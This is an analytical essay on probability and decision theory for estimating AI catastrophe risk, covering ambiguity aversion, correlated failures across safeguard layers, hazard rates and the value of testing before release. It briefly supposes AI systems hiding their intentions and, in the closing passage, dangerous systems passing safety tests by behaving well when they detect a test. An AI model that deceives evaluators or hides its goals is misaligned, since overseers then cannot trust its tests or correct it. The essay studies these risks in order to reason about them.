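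The computer scientist Judea Pearl has often criticised evidence theory. Citing a 1990 paper by Pearl, Lohn warns against treating Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper bounds on a probability, because that interpretation can fail when conflicting sources are combined. In the Dempster result above, for example, the "range" from 4.2% to 4.2% contains neither expert's figure. Pearl nevertheless thought that the theory offered "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". This praise is a better reason to ask Lohn's two questions than to rely on the combined numbers.

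### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single set of probabilities can explain. In one version, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. A person chooses between bets on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, each of which pays $10 if won.

- In the first choice, they can bet on black or on red. Many people prefer black.
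- In the second choice, they can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". Many people prefer "red or yellow".

Preferring black in the first choice implies that black is more likely than red. But yellow wins under both bets in the second choice, so preferring "red or yellow" implies that red is more likely than black. Together, these preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them.

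The pattern makes sense if people dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. The chance of winning is exactly 1/3 with black and exactly 2/3 with "red or yellow", but it could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 with red and from 1/3 to 1 with "black or yellow". The worst-case rule gives the same choices because it sets the chance of winning at 0 for red and 1/3 for "black or yellow".

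### A penalty for spread

Under the worst-case rule, a wide set of probabilities might mean that a person has little information or that they are unusually cautious. An observer can't tell which. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, separate the two. In their model, the person keeps a full distribution over the possible probabilities and values an act in two steps:

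V(act) = Σ μ(π) × φ(expected utility of the act under π)

Here π is one of the possible probabilities, μ(π) is the person's credence that it is the right one, and the function φ represents their attitude to not knowing which is right. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility, and the person can replace the distribution with its mean. If φ bends downwards, then between two acts with the same average expected utility, they prefer the one whose expected utility varies less across the possible probabilities. A stronger bend represents greater ambiguity aversion, and the worst-case rule is the limit as that aversion becomes infinite.

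Take the earlier forecaster, who faces an expected loss of either 3 or 15. Suppose their φ penalises each expected loss by its square:

- Risk known to be 6%: 6² = 36, as bad as a certain loss of 6.
- Risk of 3% or 15%: 3/4 × 3² + 1/4 × 15² = 63, as bad as a certain loss of about 7.9.

At a price of 7, the person who is sure of 6% refuses the safeguard and the forecaster buys it. Under expected utility, both would refuse. Nobody is going to learn anything before the decision, and the catastrophe can happen only once, so the usual reasons for keeping the distribution don't apply. Its spread matters because the forecaster dislikes it. (Under the worst-case rule, they would pay up to 15.)

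### Whether the penalty is an error

Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who receives different probabilities of success from different experts and thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. The manager may trust that 20% much less than a 20% chance in a lottery, and so want to act more cautiously. A government with a panel of AI experts is in a similar position. Klibanoff and colleagues call the case for treating this attitude as a standard of rationality "debatable", but think it is clear that many people would still endorse it after reflection.

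Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) go further in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, arguing that choosing a probability without information is arbitrary, and that admitting this can be more rational than acting as though one had a well-founded figure. This argument supports using sets better than it supports the smooth model, because someone who assigns a credence of exactly three-quarters to 3% has already chosen the kind of number that Gilboa and colleagues consider arbitrary.

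The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, by which a choice is rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained its implications. They argue that ambiguity-averse people would be embarrassed to find that their attitude can lead them to refuse free information or to let money they have already spent affect a later choice.

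They also offer another explanation for the choices. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, as when a dealer sells a used car, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is a sensible habit. People may carry it into a laboratory, where nobody is adjusting the urn to make them lose. On this account, Ellsberg's results don't show that people have a separate taste for known odds, and caution is justified only when someone else may be exploiting better information.

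A regulator may well be in that position, since an AI developer knows more about its own systems and has reasons to present them as safe. But the regulator can allow for this by raising its probability that a system is dangerous when the developer is keen to release it. That adjustment belongs in the risk estimate and doesn't require a further penalty for spread.

The penalty can also favour the more dangerous policy. Suppose the present policy carries a known 6% risk of catastrophe, and a new one would make the risk either 1% or 10%, with equal credence. The new policy's overall risk is lower, at 5.5%, but its average squared loss is (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5, against 36 for the present policy. The forecaster therefore keeps the present policy, accepting an extra half a percentage point of risk in order to know the odds. Someone who cares only about avoiding a catastrophe would find that hard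 to defend unless they suspect that 10% is more likely than 1%, in which case they should change the credences.

Defenders of ambiguity aversion have answered Al-Najjar and Weinstein. *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* (2009) argues that many of their criticisms don't apply to newer models, and that Ellsberg's examples aren't the best illustration of why a reasonable person might find ambiguity aversion appealing. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that the apparently absurd results reflect trade-offs that arise naturally when people face ambiguity. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with exposing a real gap in the Bayesian method, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

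## When the stages depend on the same unknown

Multiplying the average probabilities of the stages gives the right overall figure when the uncertainties about them are independent, but not when one unknown fact affects several stages. For example, if AI systems turn out to be good at hiding their intentions, people will find it harder both to give them safe goals and to catch the ones with dangerous goals. Ignoring a shared unknown like this makes the estimated risk too low if a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail, and too high if any one of many possible accidents would be enough.

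### Four safeguards that must all fail

The four-layer model that Grossi criticised comes from *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025). Its layers are technical barriers, a ban, safe goals (alignment) and the ability to detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). *AI Survival Stories* compares the model to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives at the first head and is destroyed if all four land tails. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives, within a few thousand years.

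They illustrate the multiplication with five imaginary people, whose figures for each layer suppose that the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical barriers succeed | Ban succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
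| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues write instead that the optimist puts the chance of survival 6,561 times higher, but the optimist's 99.99% chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's 34%.

They also describe a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, and they report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is right, because 0.95⁴ is 81%. But 0.75⁴ is about 32%, so the range should start there. (A lower end of 24% would need each layer to have a 30% chance of success.)

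Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, and that the strong optimist is unreasonably confident. Someone who gives technical barriers and a ban a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must still be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk below 5%.

### Undecided between the optimist and the pessimist

Suppose someone gives the strong optimist and the pessimist a credence of one-half each. The risk is 0.01% if the optimist is right and 65.61% if the pessimist is, so this person's overall estimate is the average, 32.8%. If they instead averaged the two views for each layer, they would get 50% every time, and multiplying those averages would give 6.25%, the same as the moderate optimist's estimate. Cappelen and colleagues don't consider this case, but the calculation uses only their figures.

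The gap comes from the variance, which measures how widely a quantity is spread around its mean. Let q be the chance that a layer fails, the same for every layer but unknown, and let E[ ] stand for an average weighted by the person's credences. If m is the mean of q, then:

Var(q) = E[(q − m)²] = E[q²] − 2m × E[q] + m² = E[q²] − m²

Since m is E[q], this rearranges to:

E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

The left-hand side is the chance that two layers both fail. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets E[q]², which is too low whenever q is uncertain, because the variance is then positive.

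For the undecided person, q is 0.1 or 0.9. Both values are 0.4 from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16 and the chance that two layers both fail is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The same formula works for four layers if we treat them as two pairs. Each pair fails with a chance of either 0.01 or 0.81, so the mean is 0.41 and the variance is again 0.16. The chance that both pairs fail is 0.41² + 0.16, or about 0.328.

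This is consistent with the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. The undecided person should give the first layer a 50% chance of failing, but if it fails, their credence in the pessimist's view should rise to 90%. The second layer's chance of failing then becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The third and fourth figures are about 89% and 90%, and the product of all four is 32.8%. Entering 50% for every layer is a mistake because each figure after the first should assume that the earlier layers have failed.

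The size of the error depends on how far apart the possibilities are:

| Chance that each layer fails, with equal credence | Average | Risk that all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 40% or 60% | 50% | 7.8% |
| 30% or 70% | 50% | 12.4% |
| 20% or 80% | 50% | 20.6% |
| 10% or 90% | 50% | 32.8% |

For the hesitant pessimist, the shared unknown barely changes the risk. If all four layers have the same chance of success, and that chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5% and 25%, the risk is 53.6%, while multiplying the layers' average chances of failure gives 52.2%.

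### How much the four layers share

A single fact is unlikely to move all four layers from a 10% chance of failure to 90%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each layer faces its own difficulty. Heavy investment makes technical barriers less likely to hold. A ban requires rivals in a race to stop together. AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources, which threatens alignment, and oversight depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail.

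They accept, however, that the difficulties with alignment and oversight overlap. An AI system in conflict with humanity would be both harder to control and less likely to have safe goals. If only those two layers share an unknown failure chance of 10% or 90%, and the other two each fail independently with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.41, or about 10%. That is well below 32.8% but still more than one and a half times 6.25%.

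Grossi reaches a similar figure in a different way. He expects people to control powerful AI largely by using other AI, which works only if the AI doing the controlling has safe goals. If half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods, that chance falls to 25% once alignment has failed, and the overall risk rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. (He calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) He then argues that banning research is a crude way of controlling AI. Dividing oversight's chance of success equally among methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither raises the risk to 10.4%.

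Grossi's exact figures depend on how he divides up the methods of oversight, and he acknowledges that his rule of giving equal probability to possibilities he can't tell apart is controversial. Cappelen and colleagues define the 50% for oversight as its chance of success *given that* alignment has failed, so someone who has already allowed for the loss of AI-based methods shouldn't lower the figure again. Grossi's argument is still a good reason to doubt that anyone who says "50%" out of ignorance has made that allowance.

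Dependence can also lower the risk. For two layers with different failure chances, p and q, the general rule is:

E[p × q] = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if p and q tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A story from Cappelen and colleagues suggests how it could be negative. In 2030, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

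In that story the technology eventually fails, but suppose that good early technology usually leads to good oversight later. If the technology is good, a ban might have a 90% chance of failing and oversight a 30% chance. If it is poor, alarming accidents might make a ban easier, so the ban has a 50% chance of failing and oversight a 70% chance. The average chances of failure are 70% for the ban and 50% for oversight, which multiply to 35%. The correct chance that both fail is 31%, the average of 27% with good technology and 35% with poor technology.

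A shared unknown also affects how much an additional safeguard lowers the risk. For the undecided person, a fifth layer that depends on the same unknown would lower the risk only from 32.8% to 29.5%, because it would probably fail when the others fail. A fifth layer with an independent 50% chance of working would halve the risk to 16.4%. Both layers have an average success rate of 50%, so an analyst who looked only at the averages would rate them equally.

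### The same problem in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have known about this error since at least 1981, when George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan warned of it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*. Engineers now call its source the state-of-knowledge correlation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers it in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a calculation of how often equipment failures and human errors would combine to damage a reactor.

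Suppose a reactor has two valves of the same design, and an accident requires both to fail. Nothing would make them fail together, but engineers estimate both failure rates from the same records. If those records make the design look more reliable than it is, both estimates are too low. According to the NRC, an analyst who treats the uncertainties in the two rates as independent will underestimate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it.

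The NRC also notes that ignoring the correlation can lead analysts to discard combinations of failures that matter. To keep the calculation manageable, analysts drop combinations whose estimated frequency is below some cut-off, and ignoring the correlation makes some combinations look rarer than they are. Someone modelling AI risk could make the same mistake by leaving out a route to catastrophe because it would need several safeguards to fail.

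The NRC says the importance of the correlation varies from case to case, but a typical calculation gives an idea of how large its effect is. Analysts often describe an uncertain failure probability with a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. Suppose each valve's failure probability has a mean of 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the means gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. If both valves have the same uncertain failure probability, the chance is higher by a factor of e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that probability.

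- If the distribution's 95th percentile is three times its median, the correct figure is about 1.6 times higher.
- If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, it is about 7 times higher.
- With three valves and the narrower distribution, it is about 3.8 times higher than the product of the three means.

The NRC prefers a simulation that draws the shared failure rate once in each run and uses it for every component of that type. By contrast, Bates's main simulation of AI risk drew a value for each stage separately. The NRC allows analysts to use a point estimate only after checking that the correlation is unimportant in the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, published companion guidance, *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), partly to help engineers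 recognise when point estimates are unsuitable.

As the valve example shows, the layers of an AI risk model can fail from separate causes and still not be independent. An analyst's uncertainties about alignment and a ban are correlated if the analyst's confidence in both comes from the same assumption, such as that AI progress will be slow enough for people to react. This holds even if Cappelen and colleagues are right that the two would fail for different reasons.

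Nuclear analysts have a large practical advantage, though, because they know which valves have the same design and can look up where the failure data came from. For AI, someone has to judge which estimates depend on the same assumption, and how strongly.

### One accident in many chances

The error runs the other way when a catastrophe needs only one failure among many opportunities, as it did for the forecaster's annual risk of 3% or 15% over ten years. Suppose developers will release 20 powerful AI systems. Each release carries the same risk of catastrophe, which is either 0.1% or 9.9% with equal credence, so the average is 5%. Multiplying the average chance of surviving each release gives:

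1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the risk per release is 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe over all 20 releases is about 2%. If it is 9.9%, the chance is about 88%. The average of those two chances is 45%. Using the average risk per release, 5%, gives about 64% instead, which overstates the total by nearly 20 percentage points.

| Releases | Risk using the average of 5% | Risk using 0.1% or 9.9% |
|---|---|---|
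| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 20 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 55% |

To see why, imagine that the same catastrophe could happen repeatedly. The expected number over 20 releases would be one, no matter how the 5% arises. With the two possible risks, almost all of the expected catastrophes fall in the high-risk case, which would average about two. But humanity can be destroyed only once, so a second catastrophe in the high-risk case adds nothing to the risk, while the low-risk case remains fairly safe.

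The formula for two failing layers explains this too. If s is the chance of surviving one release, the chance of surviving two is E[s²], which equals E[s]² + Var(s). A shared unknown makes outcomes tend to go the same way, so it raises the chance that every release is safe as well as the chance that every safeguard fails. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether humanity needs every attempt to succeed or only one.

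Cappelen and colleagues argue against relying on oversight. They say that people would have to control powerful AI for thousands of years, and that even small risks accumulate over such a period unless they are perfectly correlated. But someone with a 30% credence that the risk in every period is practically zero should put the chance of long-term survival at 30% or more, however high the average risk per period.

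Cappelen and colleagues offer a reason to doubt that the risk would stay so low. They argue that AI would keep gaining new abilities, and that the dangers would sometimes grow faster than the protections even if AI also helped to improve safety. The argument about accumulation therefore depends on showing that such dangerous periods would keep occurring, not just that the average risk is above zero.

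### Uncertain hazard rates and discounting

Researchers who study how people value future rewards have worked on the same mathematics. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something will go wrong, given that it hasn't yet. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, gives the example of a promised reward that you have only a 60% chance of receiving. A standard calculation values that promise at 60% of the same reward today. The probability that the promise survives until a given date therefore serves as a discount factor, the number you multiply a future reward by to get its present value.

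With a known, constant hazard rate λ, this factor is e^(−λt) after time t, which shrinks by the same proportion in each period. The biologist Peter Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, noted that people in experiments behave differently. Their choices fit a hazard rate that falls as the delay grows. He showed that uncertainty about a constant rate can produce this pattern. If someone's credence about the rate follows an exponential curve with mean k, then averaging e^(−λt) over the possible rates gives:

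Chance of surviving to time t = 1 / (1 + kt)

If the hazard is uncertain but averages 5% per period, the chance of surviving 20 periods is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. If the hazard is known to be 5%, the chance is e^(−1), or 37%. Each possible hazard rate is constant over time, but longer survival makes the low rates more likely, so the average hazard falls.

In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) applied the same idea to projects whose benefits arrive centuries later, such as slowing climate change. He argued that economists unsure of the future interest rate should average the discount factors rather than the rates.

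Suppose we think the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and a project will pay $1,000 in 200 years. With continuous compounding, the payment is worth about $135 today at 1% and less than a cent at 7%, for an average of about $68. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1% case. At the average rate of 4%, the payment would be worth only 34 cents. Weitzman proved that as the payment date gets further away, the single rate that gives the correct average falls towards the lowest possible rate.

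The risk per release behaves the same way. The constant risk that would give the correct total is 5% for one release, 2.9% for 20 and 0.8% for 100, and it keeps falling towards 0.1% as the number of releases grows. This doesn't mean that later releases are technically safer.

Weitzman's result holds only if differences between interest rates persist. If rates always drifted back towards a known average, uncertainty about them would matter much less in the very long run. Likewise, if each AI system's risk were independently 0.1% or 9.9%, the 64% figure would be correct. A forecaster needs to decide whether successive systems share a lasting feature, such as a training method that reliably produces safe goals or reliably fails to.

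### When both structures are present

Many real estimates combine the two structures, because an accident happens only if several safeguards fail, and there are many chances for that to happen. Suppose two safeguards protect against a catastrophe every year, and both have the same unknown chance of failing, which is equally likely to be 1% or 39%. The average is 20%, so multiplying the averages gives an annual risk of 4%.

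The shortcut's estimate of 4% is too low for a single year. The annual risk is 0.01% in the good case and 15.2% in the bad one, which averages to 7.6%. Over 50 years, the shortcut greatly overstates the risk. An annual risk of 4% gives an 87% chance of catastrophe, but the correct figure is about 50%, because a catastrophe is almost certain in the bad case and very unlikely in the good one.

An analyst can avoid both errors by calculating the risk for the whole period under each possible state of the shared unknown, then averaging the results. Supporters of a single probability can accept this method because it still produces one number, which is the right one to use for a bet. Supporters of keeping the distribution can point out that the stage averages alone are not enough to calculate that number.

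As with Cooke's six statements about climate change, the averages alone set only wide limits on the combined probability. If each of four safeguards has an overall 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail could be anything from zero to 50%. The figure of 6.25% comes from assuming that the safeguards fail independently of one another.

Bates's survey shows that this can matter for actual estimates of AI risk as well as invented ones. Multiplying each respondent's answers and then averaging the results, instead of multiplying the average answers, nearly doubled the mean risk, though the comparison was rough. The higher figure accounts only for differences between respondents. It leaves out any uncertainty that individual respondents had about a fact affecting several stages, such as how hard it is to build safe systems, because they gave only a single percentage for each stage.

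## When information arrives between stages

People will learn more about AI before making many of the decisions that today's risk estimates are supposed to guide. They will learn from developers' tests, small accidents, and the success or failure of research programmes. The argument for replacing a distribution with its mean covered choices made once, on present information. When evidence will arrive before a choice, people need the whole distribution, not just its mean, to interpret that evidence.

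### Two people who both say 5%

Suppose two people each estimate a 5% chance that an AI system fails in a trial, where a failure does no lasting harm. The first person has seen little evidence and holds a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. The second has seen much more evidence and holds a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 190. Each failure adds one to the first parameter, and each safe trial adds one to the second. The new estimate is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

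| | Settings of 1 and 19 | Settings of 10 and 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trials | 5% | 5% |
| After one failure | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| After 20 safe trials | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Someone who had written down only "5%" could not tell which column to follow. The estimate would stay at 5% whatever happened only if they were certain that figure was right.

Howard notes that this conflicts with how people usually think about coins. Unless they are absolutely sure that a coin is fair, seeing a head must make them think another head more likely. The size of the increase follows from the formula for two layers that both fail. If p is the unknown failure probability, then:

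P(second failure, given a first) = E[p²] / E[p] = mean + variance / mean

For the first person, the variance is about 0.00226. Dividing it by the mean of 0.05 gives 4.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 5% to 9.5%. Howard also shows that the chance of a given number of events in n trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution. The mean is the first moment, so it is enough for one trial. For two trials an analyst also needs the variance, and for three, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is.

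Howard's example is a group of nuclear plants that share a low but uncertain probability of failure. When one fails, an analyst must give the next a significantly higher probability of failing, even if the first accident did not damage it. In the earlier reactor valve example, one failure multiplies the next valve's estimated probability of failure by about 1.6 under the narrower lognormal curve and by about 7 under the wider one.

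Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, used real accidents in this way, comparing the nuclear industry's predicted accident rates with the historical record. With some simplifying assumptions, he concluded that the record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high level of confidence.

The distribution someone starts with also limits what they can conclude from evidence. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked about 2 × 10¹⁸ even numbers and found no exception. Pierre-Simon Laplace approached such problems by spreading credence evenly over the possible share of confirming cases. Someone who does this should now put the chance that the next number is an exception at about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸. But their credence that there are no exceptions at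 all is still zero, because a smooth curve gives no weight to any exact value. Similarly, someone who starts from a Beta distribution can't conclude from safe trials that a kind of AI is perfectly safe. If they think it might be, they have to give that possibility its own weight at the start.

### The humble cosmologist

In a thought experiment called the humble cosmologist paradox, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation whose makers will shut it down. He says he has no idea. When the journalist presses him for numbers, he divides the range from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to certainty into a hundred powers of ten and gives each a 1% credence. The journalist takes the mean and reports that the cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. The cosmologist is appalled, because his median was 1 in 10⁵⁰.

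The journalist's arithmetic is right. About 90% of the mean comes from the 1% credence that the risk is above one in ten. The cosmologist made the mistake de Finetti warned about when he expressed ignorance by giving equal weight to each power of ten. If he had stopped at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the same method would have given a mean of about 7%.

However, "1 in 230" alone doesn't show how his opinion should change when evidence arrives. Suppose the figure is an annual risk and a century passes without a shutdown. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, his estimate should fall to about 1 in 23,000, because surviving that long makes the highest risks very unlikely. Someone who had been sure the risk was 1 in 230 would not change their estimate.

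The story continues with a device that would prevent a shutdown for good but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. The cosmologist has five minutes to decide whether to use it. Going by the mean, he should, which many readers will find hard to accept. That conclusion depends largely on the countdown. If he had time to learn whether the shutdown risk was above one in ten, he would use the device only if it was. The overall chance of destruction would then be about 1 in 2,250, less than half the risk of using the device immediately.

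### What a test is worth

Suppose that going ahead with an AI system brings a gain of 1, and that a catastrophe would bring a loss of 30. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead has an expected value of 1 − 30p, so it makes sense only when p is below 3.3%.

If the risk is known to be 5%, going ahead is worth −0.5, so the right choice is to stop. Testing the system's risk would have no value, because the risk is already known.

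Now suppose that the risk is either 0.1% or 9.9%, with equal credence. The mean is still 5%, so without more information the developer should still stop. A test that reveals for certain which figure is right would let the developer go ahead if the risk is 0.1%, where doing so is worth 0.97. If the risk is 9.9%, they would stop and get nothing. The test is therefore worth half of 0.97, or 0.485. A developer who used only the 5% mean would see no reason to run it.

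Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one identified the right figure 90% of the time, a pass would lower the estimated risk to about 1.1%, and the test would be worth 0.338. If it were right only 60% of the time, a pass would lower the estimate to about 4%, which is still too high, so the developer would stop whatever the result and the test would be worth nothing. With these numbers, a test has to be right more than 67% of the time to have any value.

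The two people with Beta distributions would also disagree about whether to run trials. Twenty safe trials would lower the first person's estimate to 2.5%, at which going ahead is worth 0.25. The first person sees a 49% chance of that result, so a free programme of 20 harmless trials is worth about 0.12 to them. The second person's estimate would still be 4.5% after 20 safe trials, so they would stop anyway. To change their minds, the first person would need more than 10 safe trials in a row and the second more than 100.

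### Choices that cannot be undone

In the last example, someone deciding by the mean alone would stop. The chance to learn matters just as much when they would go ahead, if the choice is irreversible.

If the gain and loss stay the same but the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5.9%, the mean risk is 3%. Going ahead today is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which beats stopping for good. Now suppose a year's research would reveal which figure is right, but the delay would cut the gain from 1 to 0.9. Waiting is then worth half of 0.87, or about 0.44, which is better than going ahead today. Someone who knew the risk was 3% would have the same mean but would gain nothing by waiting, and so should go ahead today.

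The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government that waits can still build on a wilderness later, but one that builds now cannot restore it after learning that people value it more than expected. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity somewhat. The result holds even for someone who cares only about expected value, so it does not depend on a dislike of risk. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

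Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, the quasi-option value is 0.435, because learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 0.435. But someone who couldn't learn would have gone ahead and got 0.1, so the information improves their best result by only 0.335. Hanemann adds that some standard conclusions need changing when development is a matter of degree. That applies to AI, which people can adopt a little at a time.

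Irreversibility can also count against caution. The OECD points out that a policy's costs may be as irreversible as the harm it prevents, as when a government buys equipment that has only one use. If a ban on AI research would break up teams that could not be re-formed, delaying the ban would also have some value.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this reasoning to the adoption of AI across an economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, which does more damage the more capable the technology is. If a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology may be unable to switch back.

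Nobody in the model knows whether a disaster is coming. If μ is the credence that one is, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then each quiet year lowers μ:

Rate of change of μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Under the formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and add others as μ falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

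Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a later disaster more damaging, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters relatively little. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

Their adoption rule can also be used to see how collapsing the distribution to a single probability would affect adoption. At the start, the risk of a disaster is 20% × 0.05, or 1% a year. A planner who took 1% as the known annual risk would never become more confident that the technology is safe. With that fixed figure in the rule, adoption never exceeds 70% of sectors in the slower-growth case or 10% in the faster one, however many years pass without a disaster. A planner who remains uncertain about whether there is any danger at all eventually adopts the technology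 everywhere if no disaster occurs.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however widely people use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. He considers harms, such as job losses and misinformation, that may be discovered only when people use the technology. His model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also causes damage d, where d is greater than b. If a regulator allows a share x of full adoption in the first period and AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm before the second period is also x.

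Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 10 and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A regulator who could never learn anything would allow adoption only if the probability of harm was below 10%. If they can learn from use and reverse the decision, they should allow full adoption at 15%. The first period then has an expected value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But there is an 85% chance of finding that AI is harmless and enjoying the benefit later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. In general, full adoption is best if:

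Probability of harm < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Here δ is the weight on the second period, and the limit in this example is 17%. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expected-value calculation gives a plus.)

If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn between periods means that an optimistic regulator should allow less adoption at first and a moderately pessimistic one should allow more. At an 8% probability of harm, a regulator who would otherwise allow full adoption should allow only about 65% in the first period. At 11%, a regulator who would otherwise allow none should allow about 44%, but at 15% the regulator should still allow none.

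| Effect of learning on early adoption | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only by using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, may be faster for pessimists |
| People learn without using AI | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Neither model is about extinction. Gans's argument for faster adoption depends on a first-period harm that people can survive and respond to. Acemoglu and Lensman subtract damage from economic output, and they note that this may not be suitable for existential risk.

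A limited trial lets people learn from a system's use while exposing fewer users to harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator first choose between a full release and a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this works better than taxing expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who can't observe their beliefs.

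They say that when they first presented the work, people often found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026, which they describe as designed to produce information about risks before wider deployment. Anthropic in effect split one release decision into two. This suggests that Anthropic expected to learn something that could affect the second decision, but it doesn't show how probable a catastrophe was.

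### When evidence comes too late or misleads

The trials in the earlier examples were harmless. If each trial risked the catastrophe itself, the person with settings of 1 and 19 would estimate a 51% chance of disaster within 20 trials. The first failure would show that the system was dangerous, but too late for anyone to use the information. Trials that ended safely would still lower the estimate, but running them would mean taking the risk that they were supposed to avoid.

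A regulator also gains nothing from a test that would justify stopping a release if the regulator has no power to stop it or if a rival company would release a similar system anyway.

Someone who reads evidence correctly never expects to lose by looking at it for free, because they can ignore it, but misreading evidence can do harm. Suppose a regulator tests the earlier system, whose risk is either 0.1% or 9.9%, and believes that the test is right 90% of the time. In fact, dangerous systems always pass because they behave well when they detect a test. The regulator thinks the test is worth 0.338. But they will approve every dangerous system and 90% of the safe ones, which gives an expected value of −0.55, worse than stopping without testing.

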